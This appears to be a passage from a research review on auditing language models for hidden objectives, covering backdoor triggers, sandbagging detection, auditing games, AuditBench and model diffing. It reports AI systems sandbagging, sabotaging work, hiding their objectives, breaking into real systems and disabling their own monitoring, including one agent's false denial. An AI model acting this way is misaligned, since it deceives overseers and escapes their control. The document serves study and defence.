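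For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that looks for triggers in the matrices that read the residual stream ranked the trigger as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. The method had found an input pattern that the model learned to detect, which need not affect the model's behaviour.

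A comparison in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* suggests that a backdoor can sometimes strengthen the trace that training leaves on a word. By the raw score, the trigger word "protocol" ranked between 1st and 5th in three backdoored models, 107th in an honest counterpart and 18,686th in an ordinary fine-tuned model. But the comparison covered only one trigger, which came from the development set. The same study found a model whose backdoor no longer worked but whose trigger still ranked first. In another test, undoing every weight change the method had examined left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The traces show that training treated a word unusually, but they are not the mechanism behind the behaviour.

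An investigator therefore still has to test a candidate by running the model with and without it. Even if the candidate has an effect, that effect may be intended. When Bulut changed the brief to say that the new host was part of the job, GPT-6 Astra flagged only 1 of the same 47 models. A brief can help separate requested changes from unrequested ones, but it can't show whether an unrequested change was planted or accidental. For example, OpenAI's goblins were an accidental habit that would have violated almost any brief.

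## Testing whether the deviations serve a goal

A trigger or an unusual neuron can explain when the coding model leaves out its input check, but not whether the omission serves a goal. This affects how the engineers can fix the model. If it has only learned to omit one check after one phrase, they can filter out the phrase. But if it is trying to keep a way into the company's systems, it may leave a different gap once the phrase is filtered out.

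### Changing what a deviation would achieve

A goal makes behaviour depend on its consequences. Kenton and colleagues (2023) define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if they knew their actions affected the world differently. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts this definition. Neither noise nor a fixed reflex depends on consequences. A reflex produces the same behaviour after the same input even when it achieves nothing.

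The engineers first write down the goal they suspect and the behaviour it would produce. They then give the model the same coding tasks in several situations, some where an insecure function would help an intruder and some where it would not. If the model writes insecure code more often when it would help an intruder, that supports their suspicion.

| Situation in the prompt | Noise | Trigger on the word "production" | Goal of keeping a way in |
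|---|---|---|---|
| The code goes into production with no other protection | 3% | Raised | Raised |
| The code goes into production behind a filter that blocks such attacks | 3% | Raised | Low |
| The code is an exercise and will never reach production | 3% | Raised | Low |
| Customers will start using the code tomorrow | 3% | Low | Raised |

The situation with the filter is the most informative because it separates a hidden goal from a backdoor that responds to any sign of real use rather than to one word. Both would produce the same results in the other three situations. With the filter, the code is in real use but the gap is useless, so only the backdoor would raise the rate.

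The engineers can also block the usual method, for example by making the model use a library that checks inputs automatically. Omitting the check by reflex would then do no harm, but a model with the suspected goal might leave a password in the code instead. The engineers should count every kind of weakness, because a model with a goal can reach the same result by different means.

If the true rate is 5% where a gap would be useful and 1% elsewhere, the engineers need about 280 runs in each situation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 4% and 2%, they need about 1,100 runs in each situation. An unchanged rate is evidence against the suspected goal but not against other goals. It could also mean that the model misunderstood the situations or recognised them as a test. To check its understanding, the engineers can ask it in separate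 runs whether an intruder could exploit a gap in each situation.

### Comparing a goal with a reflex

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) shows how to calculate whether a system is better described as a device, which responds to inputs according to a table, or as an agent, which pursues a goal. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

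Let M_d be the probability that a weighted mixture of possible devices gives to the observed actions, and M_g the probability that a weighted mixture of possible goals gives to them. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Simpler devices and goals can get more weight, as in the description-length test, so a complicated goal has to predict much better to win.

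The experiment applied this method to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, so more than 10¹⁴ devices were possible. An agent headed for one of the balloons. At each step it took a best move with probability 1 − ε and another move otherwise, and the calculation averaged over values of ε. The results below are in bits, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the shorter description.

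| Movement of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 26 | 54 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counted as an agent, so a goal can be detectable even in clumsy behaviour. The triangle that switched goals counted as an agent only because the calculation allowed for such changes. When the calculation assumed one fixed goal, the agent description took 133 bits, and the triangle would have counted as a device.

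The calculation gave random movement a 92% probability of being a device because it had no separate option for noise. Encoding a random choice among four moves takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits in all, which is fewer than either description needs. If noise had been a third option with the same starting probability, its final probability would have been about 95%. An investigator of a language model should therefore include noise as a third explanation.

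The grid problem was also easy because there were only four possible goals. For a language model, the investigator has to think of the possible goals and predict how a model with each one would act. The observations have to include situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. If every prompt that mentions production also describes code that an intruder could reach, a goal and a trigger on the word "production" would lead to the same deviations, and collecting more such prompts will not show which one is the cause.

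### Why behaviour and simplicity are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that inferring what an irrational agent wants from its behaviour requires more than data and a preference for simple explanations. They wrote about humans, but the mathematics applies to any system that makes mistakes.

Let π be a system's policy, meaning what it does in every possible situation. Let R be a reward function, which gives the value the system places on each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the system's biases and errors. An explanation of the behaviour is any pair that satisfies

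p(R) = π

For every reward function, some planner gives the observed policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal at all. The usual remedy is to choose the simplest explanation, but three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The system values nothing and simply follows π.
- The system values exactly what it does and never makes a mistake.
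- The system values the opposite of what it does and always picks the action it values least.

Each consists of π and a short extra program. Any other explanation must also contain enough information to produce π, because applying p to R gives π. If K is the description length and c a small constant that depends on the programming language, then

K(absurd pair) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c

for every pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Reversing both parts of a sensible explanation also gives another explanation that is about as short. The new system has the opposite goal and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives.

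The proof covers the absurd explanations and the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, but they support this claim with informal arguments. They argue, for instance, that a sensible account of human behaviour has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias.

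At least two opposite explanations therefore fit the 3%. The model may aim for secure code and sometimes fail, or aim for insecure code and usually fail. More runs cannot settle this, because the proof holds even with complete knowledge of what the system does in every situation, with and without the filter. Engineers who infer a goal from a rate that follows usefulness are also assuming that the model is reasonably good at pursuing its goals.

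Assumptions about how a system errs can make it possible to infer its goal from its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent usually takes the best action and that its errors are random. This assumption fails if the errors are systematic, because an agent that keeps making the same mistake may appear to want the result. Another approach is to learn how the system errs on tasks where its goal is known, and assume that it errs in the same way elsewhere.

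An investigator can also look at how the system reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win money and think that Bob's cards are probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but her decision procedure differs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants to win money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants to lose. This test works only if the investigator knows what the quantities in the procedure represent, and working that out is also the main difficulty in reading a language model's activations.

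### Exposing sandbagging with noise

Sandbagging is a practical case of the same problem. A low test score can come from a model that is trying to answer correctly but can't, or from one that could but is trying to answer wrongly. Noise injection distinguishes the two cases on the assumption that random damage rarely makes a model better at something it is already trying to do. If damage raises the score, it has probably disrupted whatever was keeping the score low.

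In an early version of the idea, *Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) fine-tuned 18 models to choose harmless actions in role-play scenarios and 18 misaligned models to choose harmful ones when they were unlikely to be caught. It compared each harmless model with each misaligned one, for a total of 324 pairs, using only prompts on which both models gave the same answer. Adding random noise to the activations in a middle layer usually shifted the misaligned model further towards harmful answers than the harmless one. This difference identified the misaligned model in 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for comparing the models' confidence in their answers.

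The researchers had first tried adding a direction meant to represent the belief that misbehaving was safe. This identified every misaligned model, but subtracting the direction worked equally well, so the effect came from the disturbance rather than the direction's supposed meaning. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because the pairs reused the same 36 models and the tester knew that exactly one model in each pair was misaligned, which an investigator with a single suspect wouldn't know.

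Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise to the weights instead and looked for a higher test score. They tried about 100 noise strengths, with five random draws each, and calculated

φ = m / b

where b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score with noise. Some of the models underperformed because the prompt told them to, and others because fine-tuning had locked their ability behind a password.

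| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | φ, normal | φ, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instruction in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Incentive in a document | 1.08 | 1.52 |

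Across all the tests, φ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for normal models and from 1.18 to 10.29 for sandbagging ones. Normal models can score above 1 because m is the best of about 500 attempts, and some attempts will do well by luck. A simple classifier that used only φ was right 96% of the time on models it wasn't trained on.

The largest ratio needs some caution because a model that improves more than tenfold must have started below 10%, while guessing on four-option questions would give 25%. To score that low, the model had to recognise many of the right answers and avoid them, so its score was already suspicious without any added noise. Part of the increase could also come from the model guessing instead of avoiding right answers. The results on school mathematics are stronger evidence because those questions have no options to guess from.

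The test on Mistral Large comes closest to a test for a goal. The prompt told the model to do its best, but the model also read a note saying that developers would not deploy it if it did too well at arithmetic. In the control condition, the note said they would not deploy it if it did badly. The model underperformed with the first note, and wrote in its reasoning that a right answer might jeopardise its deployment. With noise added, two of the altered versions solved all 30 problems, up from 20 without noise, and neither mentioned the incentive in its reasoning. This was the only case in which the model had not been told or trained to underperform, although the researchers had arranged for it to read the note before every question.

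The engineers could not use φ on their own problem. A model that writes secure code 97% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 1.03, which is within the normal range. They could count insecure outputs instead, but they would need about 760 runs at each noise strength to detect a fall from 3% to 1%.

### The auditing game for sandbagging

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a harder test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to find which ones were hiding their abilities. The blue team didn't know how many models were hiding their abilities or how the red team had made them, but it could compare each of the five with a small model it knew to be honest.

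Two of the models were sandbagging. The red team had trained them to resemble a weaker model unless a password was present, and had given some of the models harmless quirks to confuse the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

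| Model | True behaviour | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the small reference model | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. It may have exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for sandbagging models and at most 50% for honest ones. Even so, after the first phase it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment.

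Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest weaker model. Reading them also produced false alarms. Yew was the team's own trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its mistakes suspicious because they expected a larger model to do better. An automated reader considered Baobab's score of 49.9% suspiciously close to half.

Varying the prompt didn't distinguish sandbagging models from honest ones either. The team expected encouragement, worked examples or even irrelevant Bible verses to help sandbagging models more, but Yew, an honest model, improved more than Cedar, a sandbagging one. Linear probes for deception consistently gave Cedar high scores, but they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the team did not trust the probes enough to act on their results.

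Training worked much better. The blue team fine-tuned Cedar repeatedly on one transcript of Claude solving a problem from the test, which raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on hacking challenges, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks did not help, because it held back only on hacking challenges.

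A single example also improved honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the honest reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Nearly every model learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, because the opponent always made the same moves and the model could copy the winning game. Even Oak's 35-point gain overstates its sandbagging. The password raised its score by only 13 points, so most of the gain was ordinary improvement.

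After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not, a difference too small to classify individual models. One likely reason is that Cedar and Oak imitated a fairly competent model. If a model scores 50% and could score 70%, recovering all of its ability gives a ratio of only 1.4.

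Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test whenever they can, because this removes sandbagging even if nobody can tell whether there was any. They warn that a model with a goal of its own might resist, for instance by doing well during training and holding back elsewhere. Cedar and Oak had no such goal and had simply learned to underperform unless a password was present, so the game tested whether investigators could find hidden ability, not whether they could find the reason for hiding it.

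### Judgements about deployed models

Investigators of commercial models have to make such judgements without knowing the right answer. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), which has the most experimental evidence, tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs where sabotage would bring some advantage, and found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of runs. It attributes many of these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the model played along too readily with a fictional role or pursued its assigned task too hard.

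In one experiment that varied the scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing it. When an investigator agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the sabotage rate fell from 6.2% to 0.2%. This drop is consistent with a goal of self-preservation, but sabotage also fell when the agent removed a description of the model as a powerful AI in a sandbox, even though that description had no bearing on whether sabotage would protect the model. This suggests that the model was partly acting out a familiar story.

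Across the scenarios, sabotage tended to fall close to zero when the setting was more realistic and contained fewer nudges towards misbehaviour. A model with a stable goal of sabotage would have more reason to act in a realistic setting, where it might achieve something, unless it expected to be caught. The result therefore supports overeagerness as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a model that has such a goal and is very cautious.

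In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and had found three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of information on another machine. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

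In September, Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth, based on the transcripts. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The break-ins served the goal the testers had assigned, so explaining them does not require a hidden objective. The lack of concealment is weaker evidence against a hidden objective than it seems, because a model that believes it is in an exercise has no reason to hide its actions. Three or four incidents are also too few to compare rates. Anthropic could learn more by repeating the exercises in a sealed copy of the network and varying how obvious it is that the target is real. The company has also given the evaluator METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

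In October 2026, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. One of the agents later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not consider them its most severe. The agents had treated routine instructions as permission. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said that it had no satisfying explanation, and Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, also described the cause as unknown.

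Agents that are merely over-persistent in finishing their tasks should weaken the monitoring only when it gets in the way, while agents trying to escape oversight should sometimes weaken it even when it does not slow them down. OpenAI could give agents the same tasks with a monitor that obstructs them and with one that does not, and compare how often they weaken it. The false denial needs a separate test, because an agent may deny an action if it no longer has the record of it. Giving the agent the full log and asking again would rule out that explanation.

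## Auditing for hidden objectives in blind tests

The engineers could test for a goal only after thinking of it, and an investigator examining a new model usually has no particular goal in mind. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well people do in that position. A red team trains a model to have a particular flaw. Other teams, who don't know how the red team trained the model, investigate it and report what they think is wrong, and the red team grades their reports. The sandbagging game was also an auditing game, but its investigators knew what sort of flaw to look for.

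### An objective built on invented research

The best-known game, in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), concerns a weakness in how companies train chat models. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the chat model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chat model can learn to exploit them.

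The red team invented 52 such mistakes. For example, reward models supposedly give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also trained the model never to reveal why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize doing so.

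The five remaining mistakes served as a test. The model also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit, which 47 separately learned habits would not explain. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them, so Anthropic concluded that the model was pursuing a high score.

The documents also described the five held-out mistakes, so the model might have been imitating what it had read about AI models rather than seeking a score. Anthropic therefore also tested the model on new mistakes introduced only during the test, which it could not have learned from the documents.

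In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They then trained one version on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and it exploited held-out mistakes more than a version trained only on the high-scoring answers. Both versions had read the same documents, so reading them does not fully explain the spread.

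### What the four teams found

Anthropic gave four teams varying levels of access to the model, and gave three of them a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

With only four teams, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. If one team was going to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The other teams' methods are better evidence that the data mattered. They found the small part of the data that described the reward-model mistakes, and could then read the full list or question the model about them.

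The quickest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The researcher gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that responded to documents about reward-model mistakes.

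Anthropic first thought this had extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. It later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence turned up the same documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the documents could be found without using the model.

The autoencoder was more useful for explaining a symptom. Searching the training data for text like a chocolate omelette recipe turns up only more recipes. But while the model writes that recipe, features for cooking are active, and so are features for reward-model mistakes. Anthropic switched these on and off and established that they caused the model to add the chocolate. The engineers with the coding model are in a similar position, since they have examples of insecure code but no theory of where it comes from.

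The original autoencoder had an advantage because its training data included the invented documents. When Sheshadri and colleagues used a standard autoencoder on their replication, they found one feature that was active both when the model exploited various mistakes and when it read about them. In the unmodified Llama model, that feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an investigator who looked up its usual meaning might have ignored it. The researchers did not run a game to test this.

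The teams also tried to get the model to reveal its hidden objective. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When a team started the model's answer with the opening of a private note, the rest of the note sometimes revealed that it was avoiding mention of reward models. The training against confession covered only the model's answers as the assistant, so another approach is to make it write the user's messages. These revealed something about reward-model mistakes in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model was asked to continue a text about "the assistant". In the replication, both rates fell to almost zero after training against confession, although that training had not used either method.

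### Replacing the teams with agents

A human team can play a given game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an AI investigator agent that examines another model and proposes what is wrong with it. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the March game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Its main weakness was fixing on an early hypothesis and no longer looking for others.

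When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts succeed independently 13% of the time, at least one of four will succeed in 43% of cases, and at least one of ten in 75%. But running more investigators helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason and the combining agent can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

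The autoencoder and the search of training data were the most important tools, as they had been for the human teams. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may score below 42% on an unfamiliar model.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

One planted objective is too few to compare auditing methods, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 target models made from Llama 3.3 70B. The models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others are rarer, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing flawed reward functions that a model could exploit.

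The first way of planting a behaviour used 3,000 conversations designed to bring it out, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second used 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. At this stage, models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the March 2026 blog post by Sheshadri and colleagues.

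To prevent this, the researchers either fine-tuned the models on answers rewritten to reveal nothing or used a method called KTO, which also shows the model its confessions as examples of what not to write. KTO worked better, reducing the two rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current agent might do much better. In all 13 configurations, the investigator could chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every target.

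| Tool in addition to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by another auditing agent, Petri | 30.9% |
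| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The blog post gave about 37% for chat alone. The table uses the paper's figures, which the researchers obtained after correcting an error in the training data, retraining the affected models and repeating the experiments.

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. With generated prompts, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, and the agent receives all the results at once. This worked far better than having the agent write its own inputs.

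The 58% for text completion is an average of very different results. The rate was 86.6% or 82.6% on models trained on documents, depending on how they were trained not to confess, so it must have been only about 31% on models trained on conversations. Models trained on documents probably reproduce something like those documents when they continue raw text. If so, the tool gave the agent a substitute for the training data that had decided the March 2025 game.

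White-box tools gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. They helped most with a model that criticises AI regulation when a specific law comes up. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words). But text completion with generated prompts did slightly better, finding it in 15 runs.

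KTO weakened the white-box tools, which is surprising because it trained the models only on what they wrote. One possible reason is that three of the five tools read activations on a fixed set of 50 general investigation prompts. KTO had taught the models to reveal nothing on prompts of that kind, and a behaviour that needs a specific context might not be active on those prompts anyway. Some readers took the result as evidence against using interpretability for audits, though one of them thought it counted mostly against the current tools and less against developing new ones.

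The training method affected success as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. In the second group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Each percentage in the table comes from 896 runs, but these cover only 14 behaviours in a single base model, so the tools might rank differently on another set of behaviours.

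### A model that is normal until the user is from Anthropic

One AuditBench behaviour, Contextual Optimism, works much like a backdoor. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. An investigator who asks it to review a weak research proposal will get a reasonable review unless they mention working at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with it, and none of the white-box tools helped.

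The tool that did help has the target model write the user's messages. The auxiliary model wrote a range of conversation openings, and the target continued each one as the user. Many of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent noticed this, posed as researchers from several AI companies, and found that the target gave unconditional praise only to those from Anthropic. In the versions fine-tuned not to confess, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs when the target had learned it from documents and in 14 of 16 when the target had learned it from conversations.

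The result for conversations is harder to explain. When the researchers planted the behaviour, they trained the model only on the assistant's side of the conversation, so they never directly taught it to write users from Anthropic. It seems to have learned which users the behaviour was for, and this affected the users it invented.

The method resembles the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which also gets a model to write the user's message and searches that text for the trigger. But the agent did not need a recurring string, because it could recognise that different sentences expressed the same affiliation. It then ran a controlled comparison to confirm the suspicion. In the replication of the reward-model objective, the same tool failed after the model was trained not to confess, so a model's developer may be able to block it.

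### Evidence that the agent does not use

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by giving each tool's output directly to another model, asking whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour, and comparing the results with the agent's success.

One cause is that agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could start the model's answer for it, they often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

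False leads are a more serious problem. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misalignment that it did not have. The agent noticed that the steered and normal answers differed, investigated the confession, and had less time for anything else. Steering lowered the agent's success rate by 11 points on the models trained on documents and fine-tuned against confession. An investigator who treats every confession as evidence would also follow false leads on a model that has no hidden misalignment.

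Petri's summaries misled agents in another way. Petri turns short written instructions into long test conversations, and its standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Agents with the summaries found the model's tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but found its concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

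Agents also saw the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Another target grows more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents reported it as sycophancy.

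### Ten guesses and no clean models

AuditBench allows an agent ten guesses, and every target has a planted behaviour. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without messaging the target. The agents did not have the list, but flattery and deference are obvious first guesses for a chat model. To measure how much of an agent's success comes from guessing, one could run the same agent on unmodified Llama and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

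A stricter scoring rule makes lucky guesses rarer. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used the AuditBench investigator to look for planted preferences and counted a session as successful only if the report named the exact preference, such as owls or Fanta. A report that the model "seems biased" counted as a failure. This rule still does not show how often the investigator would report a planted preference in a clean model.

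An audit can also uncover a real flaw that nobody planted. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 of their agents' transcripts for unplanned behaviour, they found that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all from models trained with KTO. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training examples mistakenly had a user's message as the model's answer. Retraining the worst-affected model on corrected data reduced the rate from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives.

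The search had also flagged other odd behaviours. The researchers tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 new samples, but each appeared in less than 1% of the samples, so they may have been chance results of sampling. An agent reading only the original transcripts could have reported any of them as a hidden behaviour.

### Tests with clean controls

Few published tests include clean models that the investigator could wrongly accuse. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes such a test with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were benign. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur removed the patterns the monitor used to detect deception.

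An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to examine the results. The researcher classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability that a model was a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32 on average.

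Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but its overall reports on the other two models left it out. Those two models' average misalignment scores were no higher than those of the benign models, which also behaved badly at times. Treutlein and colleagues attribute this to "diffuse, erratic misalignment" that hid the few incriminating cases in the average. The researcher found these cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, including those the agent had marked as bizarre.

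Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. But both benign models scored clearly worse. An auditor who flagged every model that scored worse than the released one would have caught all three saboteurs but also wrongly accused both benign models.

Two clean models are too few to establish a false positive rate. The benign models also raised real suspicions, and one had given a false report while acting as a monitor. The saboteurs were easier to detect because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. The researchers expect much more difficulty detecting a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, as the missing input check does, because an auditor would have to compare rates across many tasks instead of looking for one incriminating transcript.

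In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues paired each flawed model with a matched control. They trained five models to misbehave, for example by not warning users about obvious dangers, but only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. They trained the controls on the same user prompts but always with good answers.

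They then tried ten attacks that auditors commonly use, such as starting the model's answer for it or having it speak as someone other than the assistant. The attacks produced the bad behaviour about equally often in the flawed models and the clean controls. Without the controls, an auditor might have taken these answers as proof of a hidden flaw.

Kane and colleagues separated the pairs by training instead. They fine-tuned each model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but allowed only a small, randomly chosen fraction p of the parameters to change. They expected a model that already has the behaviour to need less change to show it everywhere. To compare models that learn at different speeds, they calculated

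R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training all parameters)

With 5% of the parameters, each flawed model learned its behaviour more fully than its control did. With too few parameters, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour. The method also distinguished models with seven AuditBench behaviours from the unmodified base model, Qwen3-14B, using examples that were merely related to the planted behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen those seven partly because the models showed them clearly.

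An investigator has to suspect a behaviour before collecting examples of it, and the method does not show when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues did not measure the method's false positive rate. The engineers could estimate that rate for insecure code by applying the method to several clean models fine-tuned from the same base as theirs and counting how many learn to write insecure code as quickly as the suspect model does.

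### Comparing a target with its base

Investigators who have the base model can compare it with the target, a method known as model diffing. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) tested two versions of this method on AuditBench. The first keeps only the strongest term of each weight difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ in the notation used earlier. This isolates the planted behaviour, so fine-tuning must have concentrated much of it in a single direction per matrix.

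The second version compares the two models' next-token predictions instead of changing the weights. It amplifies the differences, so words that fine-tuning made more likely can appear even if the target would normally almost never choose them. It also works without the base model if the investigator instead uses a reference model instructed to behave safely.

In model diffing, removing all but the strongest term gave substantially better results than earlier methods on models trained on documents, which were already the easiest to audit, but hardly any improvement on models trained on conversations. Comparing predictions worked about as well.

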